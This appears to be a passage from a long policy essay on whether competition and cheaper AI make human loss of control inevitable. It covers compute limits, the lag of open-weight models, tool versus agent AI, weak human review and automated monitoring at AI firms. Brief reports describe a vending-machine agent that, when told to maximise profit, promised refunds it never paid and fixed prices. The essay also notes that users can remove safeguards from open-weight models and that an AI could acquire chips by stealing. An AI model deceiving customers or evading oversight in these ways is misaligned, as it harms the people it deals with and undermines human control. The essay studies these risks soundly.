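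But the leaders' advantage shrinks if they stop improving their systems. Pilz and colleagues describe "performance ceilings", beyond which further improvement brings little benefit. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. A moratorium creates a similar ceiling by law, because companies that obey it stay where they are while everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers can build the dangerous systems. They expect a long pause to need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and even then, they write, full control "may remain an elusive goal".

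### How quickly open-weight models catch up

People can avoid the cost of training a model by downloading an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

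Epoch's data include two developers that reached similar capability with very different amounts of computation. Epoch estimates that Musk's company, xAI, used $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about $4.2\times10^{24}$ to train DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that scored almost as well five months later. A limit of $10^{26}$ operations would have forbidden the first model and allowed the second. Grok 4 was probably unusually wasteful, so the 120-fold difference overstates how much efficiency improved in those five months, but a limit on computation would have to deal with efficient developers too.

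The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI cautioned that two closed models released in April had made unusually large jumps that open developers might not match on the same schedule.

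Later tests suggest that the caution was justified. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, found the new Chinese model significantly less capable than the latest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. These results come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend in either direction. The lag may also be longer than estimated, since *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

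Even a year's lag would be too short for defenders to prepare for a dangerous system, and AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But this lag exists in a world where leading companies keep building better models and followers learn from them. If nobody trains a superhuman model, nobody can release, steal or distil one. The short lag is therefore strong evidence that governments could not keep superhuman AI in a few hands for long, but much weaker evidence that they could not stop people from building it.

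### When delay becomes eventual failure

Whether a restraint must fail in the end, as eventual inevitability implies, depends on the total risk of breakdown over all future years. If the yearly risk $t$ years from now is $h(t)$, the chance that the restraint survives for $T$ years is

$$S(T)=\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

A constant risk makes failure certain eventually because it adds up without limit. A risk that starts at 1 per cent a year and steadily halves every decade adds up to only $0.1/\ln 2$, or about 0.144, over all time.

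So a restraint has some chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total risk finite. In the third row below, the risk falls to half its starting level after ten years, a third after twenty and a quarter after thirty. It keeps falling, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1 per cent | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years | Survives for ever |
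|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 34% | About 0% | 0% |
| Stays the same | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| Falls slowly | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| Halves every decade | 90% | 87% | 87% |

In the third case, restraint is certain to fail eventually but has a 32 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Proving that restraint must eventually fail therefore doesn't by itself show that it will fail soon enough to matter.

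The falling cost of AI could push the world towards the top row. Suppose ten developers can build a forbidden system, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is about 1 per cent a year. If the number of capable developers doubles every five years and nothing else changes, the annual risk doubles too, and restraint will probably fail within twenty years. To reach the bottom row instead, governments would have to improve enforcement faster than access widened, halving each developer's risk of breaking the rules about every three years and four months.

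These rates are invented, and a sixfold yearly fall in cost might bring in new developers much faster than this. But new developers may also be less dangerous than the first ones. The leading companies have the staff, the chips and a strong financial reason to build superhuman AI, while most universities and small firms that could afford an illegal training run would not want to risk prison for it. Most states able to build nuclear weapons have likewise chosen not to, though uranium enrichment has never become possible with a dozen machines in a small room, as AI training might.

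### Whether costs would keep falling under a ban

Every estimate above comes from a period in which companies were racing, spending more each year and learning from each other's models. Restraint would change those conditions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by researchers at the University of Chicago, reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate, so developers could not have found them in small experiments and then scaled them up. If this is right, a limit on computation would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective.

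Catching up would also be slower under a moratorium on superhuman AI, because followers would have no superhuman model to copy. Today they can distil an existing model, and they know that what they are attempting is possible. MIRI's high figure is therefore a good guide to how fast people could reproduce today's models, but a poor one for how fast a ban on *new* capabilities would decay.

Suppose a ban reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to twofold. After five years, matching a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would take $3.1\times10^{24}$ operations instead of $1.3\times10^{22}$, or about 3,000 chips for a month instead of 12 chips. Efficiency would probably keep improving under a ban. Hernandez and Brown found a 1.7-fold yearly improvement during a period when researchers had far less computation than they have now, and the best data for future models might come from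 people using permitted models. Chip makers would also keep improving their products for other customers, though they might invest less if AI companies bought fewer chips.

Monitoring may get cheaper as well, because inspectors could use cheaper AI to search satellite images, customs records and network traffic. But many ways of checking an agreement rely on training being a huge industrial activity that uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Cheaper inspection helps a great deal when a forbidden training run needs 3,000 chips, but much less when it needs twelve. At that point governments would have to rely on informants, controls on chip sales and the threat of punishment.

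Defences could reduce the harm from a breach even if they did not prevent it. Their success would depend on whether a given technology favours attackers or defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. In this case attackers could use the defenders' own fixes to find the flaws. Pilz and colleagues raise the more serious difficulty that leaders cannot safely use advanced AI for defence if they cannot control it.

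If a limit on training fails, people still have a second chance to prevent succession. AI systems that ran most of the economy and government would need enormous numbers of chips, even if someone had trained the first of them on a dozen. Governments could still see those chips and cut off their power, unless the system can get more chips by earning money or stealing before anybody notices.

### What a temporary delay could achieve

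A delay that is certain to end could still prevent succession if people used the time to make superhuman AI controllable. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of learning to control it reliably. A ten-year delay would give them about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in time, and a twenty-year delay about 64 per cent. If they succeed, governments would no longer need the ban to last, because people could build such systems and keep the final say, provided they still wanted to.

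Governments could also use the time to build the inspection system that longer restraint would need, and to pass laws on what AI may own and decide. Both are easier while there are only a few large developers to regulate. A delay would also give them time to find out how dangerous the technology is, as biologists did after their pause in 1974. But if companies respond to a moratorium by moving their safety researchers to other products, ten years of delay may achieve very little.

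A delay that ends suddenly could even make things worse. After five years of sixfold annual gains, a company that broke the limit with a run of $10^{26}$ operations would get a model that would have taken nearly $8\times10^{29}$ operations at the start. People would face several new levels of capability at once, with no experience of the levels in between. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps and testing the models at each one, but they would have to end the restraint deliberately, before someone else broke it.

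## Whether competition favours autonomous AI over AI tools

Even if people cannot stop each other from building superhuman AI, they could avoid succession by using it only as a tool. The third premise of the argument is that firms that tried this would go out of business.

The premise is that once AI can do a job alone, a firm that keeps people involved in it will lose to one that does not. The firm loses only if it is more expensive, slower or worse than its rival by enough that customers or investors leave. The premise concerns only who does the work. A firm could remove every employee from its daily operations and still have human owners who could overrule or replace the software.

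### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would find the best route in the same way and then drive it. Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so even very capable AI could be limited to giving advice.

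In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI tools will not stay competitive because people want results, such as reaching a destination or making a profit, more than advice. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to study and test its own guesses. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict moves in games between people, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

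The example is good evidence that acting helps a system to learn. But a developer who trains a system this way can still sell it as a tool. Some of the strongest chess programs learned by playing themselves, and people use them to analyse their own games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this won't always work, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. This worry about control would apply even without competition.

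Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders illustrate the argument from competition with room cleaning. If a company gives its cleaners better vacuums or robotic arms, someone still has to be in every room, so it can clean only as many rooms at once as it has cleaners. If it instead builds a robot that cleans alone, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once without workers. The founders think the same is true of virtually every job. They accept that AI will assist workers while its abilities are limited, but expect it to replace them in the long run, so they call the choice between tools and agents a false one.

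### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) imagines superhuman AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Suppose a town wants a bridge. One program discusses what the town needs, another turns the answers into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The town then picks one. Drexler argues that such services could together offer everything a single general agent could. He also expects competition among developers to eliminate systems that pursue anything besides their task, because the extra activity wastes resources.

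Drexler disagrees with the Mechanize founders less than he seems to. The AI services he describes can do whole jobs without human help, and they include agents with bounded tasks. A thousand robots that each clean a room when a customer orders it would fit his picture. The room-cleaning argument is a good answer to the view that AI will always need a worker beside it, but it doesn't settle who chooses the AI's tasks.

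Drexler's picture is also less stable than it looks. He concedes that someone will probably build general agents unless people actively prevent it, because services that can develop any kind of AI can also develop general agents. He thinks agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be especially hard to deal with.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a mortgage application takes ten hours of work, and the last hour is a loan officer's review. If AI did the other nine hours instantly, the application would still take an hour. As long as the review can't be shortened, no AI can make the whole process more than ten times faster.

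In general, if the review takes a share $h$ of the original time and AI does everything else $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{k}}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward this rule in 1967 for machines that split a job among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI by treating agents as the processors and the new, unfamiliar part of a task as the share that needs a person.

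A rival that also gave the review to AI would be $k$ times faster than the original process and $1+h(k-1)$ times faster than the firm that kept the reviewer.

| Review's share of the original time | Review in a ten-hour job | Greatest possible speed-up with a reviewer | Rival's advantage if AI is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 10 times | 1.9 times | 10.9 times | 100.9 times |
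| 2% | 12 minutes | 50 times | 1.2 times | 3.0 times | 21.0 times |
| 0.1% | 36 seconds | 1,000 times | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |

Dropping the one-hour review makes a firm less than twice as fast if its AI is ten times faster than people, but about a hundred times as fast if its AI is a thousand times faster. The pressure to remove the reviewer therefore grows as AI gets faster, even if the reviewer does the same job as before. Branwen points out that a firm may eventually do better to replace the reviewer with AI that is worse at reviewing but much quicker. Shortening the review to 36 seconds would remove most of the delay, but nobody can check ten hours of work in that time.

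These ratios exaggerate the competitive pressure in many markets. With AI a thousand times faster, the bank that keeps its loan officer answers in about an hour and its rival in 36 seconds, a difference few people buying a house would care about. If the officer costs £40 an hour, the rival saves at most £40 on a loan of perhaps £200,000. Keeping the officer limits how fast the bank can answer each application, but it can still process many at once by hiring more officers.

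In some markets speed decides who wins. High-frequency traders buy and sell in fractions of a second, and if a person accounts for half of a trading system's delay, improving the software can at most double its speed. Human delay limits missile defence in the same way. Firms also quickly stop using people for work where each case is worth very little, such as answering a customer's question about a late parcel, because a few minutes of an employee's time can cost more than the sale earned.

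The number of people could eventually become a limit too. If a firm started with 100 reviewers, doubled its output every year and hired reviewers in proportion, it would need over 3 billion after 25 years, which is most of the world's workforce. A rival without reviewers could keep growing. Few markets keep doubling for that long, but the Mechanize founders expect this kind of growth from AI. The firm could escape the limit by having its reviewers check only a sample of cases and using AI to pick the ones most worth checking. It would then have delegated the work while keeping the right to overrule the AI.

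### Errors, and who pays for them

The most obvious reason to keep people involved in the work is that AI makes mistakes. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm needed a rescue within days. Branwen mentions the case to show that trading firms can't afford enough human oversight to stop a disaster in time, but it also shows how much money a firm can lose without that oversight.

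*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how much a firm chooses to spend on checking its AI, weighing the cost of checks against the share of the damage it would have to pay for. In this theoretical model, firms check more when they pay for more of the damage or use more agents, and less when the AI is more reliable. If nobody makes them pay for failures, they check as little as they can.

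If a wholesaler uses AI to place orders and one order in a thousand contains an error that does £5,000 of damage, the average damage is £5 an order. A clerk who checks each order for £2 and catches 80 per cent of the errors prevents £4 of damage an order. If the wholesaler pays for all of the damage, the clerk is worth employing. If it pays for less than half, because most of the loss falls on customers who can't recover the money, it does better without the clerk.

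If the AI improves and makes one such error in ten thousand orders, the clerk still costs £2 an order but prevents only 40p of damage, so the wholesaler will drop her even if it pays for all the damage. Liability therefore protects a reviewer's job in the long run only where one error could be ruinous. If each error did £1 million of damage, the clerk would prevent £80 of damage an order.

But by then the firm might use a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. A person who makes different mistakes would still be useful, even if she were a worse checker overall.

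At some point a human reviewer may cause more errors than she prevents. "Advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, shows how. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested several moves and the person picked one, and that choice still won games. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People now mostly help by preparing openings before the game.

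Branwen suspects that airline pilots may be going the same way, since human error causes the vast majority of accidents. Accident records are weaker evidence, because they include the crashes that pilots caused but not the ones they prevented. Chess is also an unusually clear case, because both players know what winning means, find out within hours whether they have won, and lose little if they haven't.

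### Judgement, taste and human company

In much other work, part of the job is to find out what someone wants. Drexler argues that human oversight of a design is valuable for this reason, since a bridge that nobody likes is a bad design however strong it is. Today people also contribute experience that no one has written down, such as knowing that a certain supplier's August deliveries are always late, though AI may acquire this knowledge too. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over any task whose results people can measure, and regard the remaining human advantages as precarious.

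Deciding what a customer wants is harder for AI to take over, because the customer is the authority on it. But Drexler also expects AI to predict human approval well, and if its predictions were good enough, it would not need to ask her. She might then only accept or refuse the result, which takes very little work but is still a decision.

Some customers want a person to do the work even if AI could do it as well. Nervous patients may distrust a machine, though that preference could fade as they get used to it. A more lasting preference is for things that are valuable because a human did them. People still watch human chess champions, although a program on a phone would beat them. Catalini and colleagues predict that buyers will pay extra for proof that a person made something, and that teaching and mentoring will keep some of their value even if AI does them better. This could keep many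 people in paid work indefinitely, provided their customers have money. It would give them little control over the economy, though, because jobs such as playing the piano at weddings don't involve deciding what gets produced.

### Products that help workers compete

Drago argues that automation will create demand for its own competitor, because workers who fear losing their jobs will pay for AI that makes them better at those jobs. He calls this a countermarket and compares it to the market for weight-loss drugs that fast food helped to create. Individual workers outnumber the companies that want to replace them, so developers who sell to workers would get feedback faster. Their products might then become cheaper with scale, as solar panels did.

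This is plausible for the next few years, and Drago and the Mechanize founders agree that AI that assists people is more useful today than autonomous AI. Over a longer period, the comparison with solar power is less encouraging. Solar panels became competitive because governments subsidised them for years while their cost fell. Cheaper software would lower only part of the cost of a worker with an AI assistant, because the worker still has to earn a living.

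Drago admits that such workers may not always stay competitive at every task. He also thinks the market for these products depends on ordinary people having money to spend, and could collapse once enough of them lose their jobs. He quotes Barnett's estimate, made before the Mechanize essay, of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. If Barnett is right, these products could lose their customers.

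### Someone to sue

People also want a responsible party when something goes wrong. A court can't usefully fine or imprison software, and an AI system has no savings to compensate a victim. An insurer needs a policyholder who pays premiums and has something to lose. Unlike the need to catch errors, this reason doesn't weaken as AI gets better, because it depends on who owns property and whom the law can punish. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the profit in an automated economy to go to whoever can guarantee results and absorb the losses when they fail.

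But one responsible party can be liable for many machines. A company with a thousand cleaning robots needs an owner and an insurance policy, but not a thousand cleaners. Courts and insurers therefore give firms a reason to keep a human owner, or at least a company that belongs to humans, while they automate all the work. Even this would change if the law let AI systems own property and be liable for their own debts.

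### Reviewers in name only

Firms that keep a person in charge of an AI system may find that she can't supervise it properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, build on a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is happening, so she is poorly prepared to step in when she is most needed. People who approve one request after another from an AI agent tire and stop reading what they approve. Even experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

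Some of this evidence is recent and self-reported. But the danger is familiar from earlier kinds of automation, and it may be hard to notice. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before a particular failure reveals it. Catalini and colleagues describe a slower problem, which they call the "missing junior loop". Senior staff learn to judge work by doing it early in their careers, so if AI does all the junior work, a firm will eventually have nobody qualified to review it.

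Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and building pauses into the software to make them think. All of this takes time and money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of an agent, that it works by itself. A firm with careful reviewers may therefore have to compete with one whose reviewers approve everything, and customers will struggle to tell them apart. Competition then rewards firms for letting human review become a formality, even if they keep their reviewers.

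### Work and final authority

The arguments that competition favours autonomous AI over AI tools are strong where results are easy to measure, speed matters, and errors do little harm or the harm falls on someone else. If AI keeps improving, more kinds of work will meet these conditions. Competition then rewards firms that delegate tasks, and even whole jobs, to AI.

AI succession also requires people to give up final authority. Competition would bring that about only if firms whose owners can overrule their AI lost to firms whose owners can't. Drexler gives a good reason to doubt that they would. He expects competition to favour AI control of fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade. Strategic decisions are slower and have larger consequences, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. American nuclear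 strategy, for example, allows for an immediate counterattack but took decades to plan.

The bottleneck arithmetic supports him here, because it applies only to steps that hold up the rest of the work. Suppose a shipping company lets AI plan its routes, set its prices and book its ports, while the board decides once a year whether to enter a new market. The ships keep sailing during the two weeks the board takes to decide, so the delay hurts the company only if the opportunity shrinks in the meantime.

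Human decision-making might become too slow if AI made everything else faster. A board that took two weeks to decide would be too late if rivals could enter the market, build terminals and sign up the customers in ten days. Drexler thinks such rapid changes of strategy would rarely be needed, and that leaders could handle them by choosing quickly from a list of good options or by approving flexible plans in advance. But leaders who choose in a hurry from an AI's list depend heavily on that AI. Branwen cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

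Owners might also make worse decisions than their AI. Suppose a company would grow by 10 per cent a year if its owners never interfered, but grows by 9 per cent because they sometimes do. After fifty years it is about 63 per cent of the size it could have been. It is still more than seventy times its original size, and its owners may think keeping control was worth the slower growth. They could also keep the right to overrule the AI but rarely use it, which would barely slow growth.

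The larger expense is keeping that right usable. A supermarket chain that handed its buying to software would have to keep paying for the staff, practice and tests that would let people take the job back. Competition could therefore lead firms to give up control if those precautions cost enough to drive customers away. If they added 1 per cent to costs, a bank or a drug company could absorb that easily, but a supermarket chain often makes only two or three pence of profit on each pound of sales, and a rival that skipped the precautions could undercut it.

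## How much work and authority companies have handed to AI

If competition forces firms to give up final authority as well as work, the firms that use AI most should be among the first to give it up. By late 2026 some of them had delegated a great deal of work to AI, and much of the checking too, but their managers could still overrule the AI or switch it off. It is much less clear whether delegating more helps a firm beat its rivals, because hardly anyone has measured the effect.

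### How many firms use AI

The US government regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms had, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. By July 2026 the share was about 22 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services; it now covers any business function, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

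This survey counts a florist who asks a chatbot to draft one email as an AI user, along with a bank that processes every loan with AI. The working paper found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions. Use was more common among large firms: 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, as did between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But nearly four in five American firms still report no recent use.

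For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. In each function, at most 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents, and the most common functions were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The respondents are not typical, since nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI regularly.

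Firms that build AI into their own software hand over more work to it than people who chat with it do. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface showed a pattern of automation, compared with about 50 per cent of uses on its website. The businesses were early adopters and used Claude mostly for coding and office tasks. A firm that automates a task this way can usually switch the program off.

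### More code than products

Software companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI, so they offer the best evidence of how it affects output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

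The company gave the researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46, though some other methods gave lower figures. They consider this an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it.

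New code earns a company nothing until it reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, using some internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180 per cent more batches of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

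The gain shrank further when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps grew in most of them. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the bottleneck that people create when they review and release what AI writes. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. For an invented product in which code $c$ and human effort $h$ matter equally, output is

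$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 c^{-3}+\tfrac12 h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. To increase output further, a firm would have to add people or let AI do the later stages as well.

### Who approves the code

By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 and assuming that the shares and the volume changed from the same starting point.

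| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that went through without human review rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes later, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure would miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

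Approving a change to a program is a decision, though a small and reversible one. This is the clearest case so far of a firm removing human judgement because it slowed the work down, as the market premise predicts. But the immediate pressure came from a target that management had set and could withdraw. Managers could also bring back human review for every change, so they had delegated the authority to approve changes but not given it up.

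Other organisations have kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The rate fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", who run many agents at once. This group was already lightly supervised in early 2024, when other people reviewed only about half of its work.

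### Authority inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI have the most practice using it and the best access to it. If competition rewards handing over authority to AI, they should feel the pressure early.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from start to finish while a person supervises. Epoch AI developed the rating scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as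 Slack messages.

A person who supervises many agents may exercise little real oversight. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passed only about 50 of them to people. Staff also see the results of the tasks they assign, so human oversight goes beyond these 50 records. But other AI now does most of the routine policing of AI at Anthropic, while people set the rules and handle the worst cases.

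Agents still depend on people for direction. An October 2026 report on Anthropic's workforce, by two of its economists and two outside researchers, found that agents working interactively with employees worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Engineers were saving about five times as many batches of code as six months earlier, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one who felt surrounded by "an army of Claudes". In an earlier staff survey, most employees told Anthropic they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of their work.

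In the same workforce report, junior staff made up 9 per cent of new technical hires, down from 27 per cent in early 2025. If that continues, Anthropic could face the "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues describe. Total technical hiring still grew, however. The report also acknowledges that a young company that tripled in size within a year is a poor guide to other employers.

Two other findings suggest that people still do much more than monitor the AI. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also saw signs that autonomous work could soon matter more. OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour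 tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's index are the companies' own measurements. A company that sells AI agents benefits if customers believe agents can do most of the work, but it also wants regulators to believe that people remain in charge. The phrase "Claude leads under human supervision" serves both aims. METR's finding carries more weight, though METR worked at Anthropic's invitation.

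### Shops run by AI

A few experiments have gone beyond tasks and put AI in charge of a business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to employees who argued for them, and lost money.

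Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to ordinary procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Customers could still manipulate it. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give its stock away, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

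Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In the first version, in early 2025, the best model finished with about $2,200 on average, but every model lost track of the business and failed in some runs. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported an average of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a revised version. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it promised refunds that it didn't pay and fixed prices with competitors. A real shop that did this would risk fines and lose customers, so it would earn less.

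These experiments test the handover of management decisions more directly than any survey, and the results improved quickly. However, none had an AI manager compete with a human one in the same market with real customers. The owners also kept the power to change the rules or close the shop, and in Project Vend they used it to add the procedures that stopped the losses.

### Whether firms that delegate more win

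The market premise needs evidence that firms which hand over more to AI take customers, investment or market share from rivals which hand over less.

In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. In most business functions, these high performers were more than three times as likely as other respondents to say their organisation was scaling agents. They were also more likely to say it had redesigned its workflows around AI.

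This is weak evidence that delegation causes success. The survey sorted people by how much profit they attributed to AI, so it is unsurprising that those who attributed the most also reported using it the most. Profitable firms may simply have more money to spend on agents, and nobody checked the answers against company accounts. McKinsey also earns fees by helping firms adopt AI. High performers were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check AI's output, so the correlation is as much a reason to keep people involved as to delegate more work.

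Among all respondents, 37 per cent said AI had contributed at all to operating profit, the same as the year before, although many more large organisations were using agents. Competition can hide the benefit of AI, so this may be weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. Suppose every parcel company in a city uses AI to save £1 a parcel, and competition then lowers prices by £1. None of them makes more profit, but a company without AI would have to match the lower price without the saving. Flat profits can therefore be consistent with strong pressure to adopt. This explanation works better for an industry in which nearly everyone has adopted AI than for an economy in which most firms have not.

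There is some direct evidence that software sellers are losing sales because of AI. In the same survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. The sellers lost these sales to their own customers, which could happen however much of their own work they had delegated to AI.

Early adopters' expectations are not a reliable guide to what AI will do for them. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the reasons businesses gave for adopting AI with what later happened in their industries and found no consistent match. The study looked at whole industries, so it could not have detected one firm outperforming another.

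Managers may act on the belief that they must delegate work to AI before anyone has shown that the belief is true. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists to hedge funds, for a November 2026 study summarised in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Most of the value they reported came from doing more work or providing better service, and only two firms said that employees had lost their jobs to automation. But five had dismissed staff who refused to use AI, and about two-thirds had reduced hiring because of it. All 58 were paying Anthropic customers, so the study leaves out firms that had tried AI and given up.

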